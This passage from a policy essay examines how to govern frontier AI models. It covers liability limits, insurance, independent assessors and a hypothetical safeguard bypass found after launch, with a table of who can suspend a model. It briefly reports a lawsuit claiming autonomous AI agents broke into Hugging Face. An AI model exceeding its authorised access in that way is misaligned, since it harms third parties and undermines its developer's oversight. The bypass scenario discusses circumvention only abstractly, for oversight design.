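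Courts are beginning to hear such claims. Besides California's lawsuit, OpenAI faces a class action alleging that it violated a computer fraud law in the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company, according to Duball. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply.

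Liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose that delaying a model for a month costs its developer $200 million and would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, so society gains from the delay. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, half the cost of waiting, so a company that considered only the money would launch. The incentive to delay weakens further if victims can't prove which model an attacker used, or if the attacker could have done the same with another model.

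Congress could answer this objection by requiring insurance, or by penalizing unsafe practices even when nobody has been harmed. An insurer with its own money at stake would want to inspect the safeguards before launch. But insurers have little experience of AI disasters on which to base a price, so they might refuse to cover the largest risks.

Assessors also need some independence from the companies that pay them, because a developer that chooses its own assessor can hire the one it expects to be most lenient. Mingyan Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centres would provide that independence for cyber tests. Congress could also have a public body assign private auditors to companies.

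### One bypass under four arrangements

Suppose that three days after a new model launches, a researcher finds a narrow way to bypass its safeguards. The bypass unlocks some borderline security tasks, and nobody knows whether it can unlock worse ones. Millions of people use the model, and a comparable open-weight model is due out in four weeks. The statute in the table is hypothetical, since no American law of this kind exists, and it copies the emergency procedure for drugs.

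| Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own tests and account records | Within hours | Nobody, though some customers may have claims under their contracts |
| Executive officials | Intelligence, government tests and whatever the developer shares; they may keep all of it secret | Within hours | The developer can challenge an order in court, but has little to challenge after an informal request |
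| A regulator under a statute | Published criteria and the regulator's own tests | Hours for a temporary suspension, days for a reviewed decision | The developer, first at a hearing and then in court |
| The developer, with an assessor and liability | Its own tests and the assessor's report | Hours for a first response, days for the report | Nobody at the time; injured people can sue later |

The right decision depends on the chance that someone can extend the bypass. Call that chance q. Let h be the daily harm if someone does extend it, and c the daily cost to users of switching the model off. Another day's shutdown is worthwhile if

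q × h > c

In an invented example, a shutdown costs $20 million a day and the harm would cost $1 billion a day, so the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%. On the day of the discovery, a cautious person might estimate the chance of harm at 5% and switch the model off. If two days of testing lower the estimate to 0.5%, they should switch it back on. This is why a short suspension can be reasonable on thin evidence when an open-ended one is not.

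The developer has the best information about q and a financial reason to estimate it too low. Officials have a reason to estimate it too high, because the public would blame them for an attack but probably not for millions of hours of lost work. In June, Anthropic and the administration disagreed in this way, and no independent party was responsible for settling the question.

Under the hypothetical statute, a regulator could suspend the model for, say, 72 hours, and would have to present evidence at a hearing to extend the suspension. This option fits the example best, if the regulator has staff who can run the tests in that time. An assessor who already knows the model could help run them, but one hired after the discovery would probably finish too late. Liability would have little direct effect that week, though a developer that expected lawsuits would have more reason to look for bypasses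 before launch and to keep good records.

All four have options between leaving the model untouched and switching it off. The developer could block all advanced security work for ordinary accounts while it repairs the safeguard, and most users would lose nothing. It can do this faster than anyone else, so officials should usually start with a written request like the one Lutnick could have sent in June.

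The open-weight model comes out four weeks later. h then falls towards zero because attackers no longer need the bypass, and continuing the shutdown mainly hurts legitimate users. No developer or government body can recall the new model, so software makers have until its release to fix whatever flaws the researcher's method could find.
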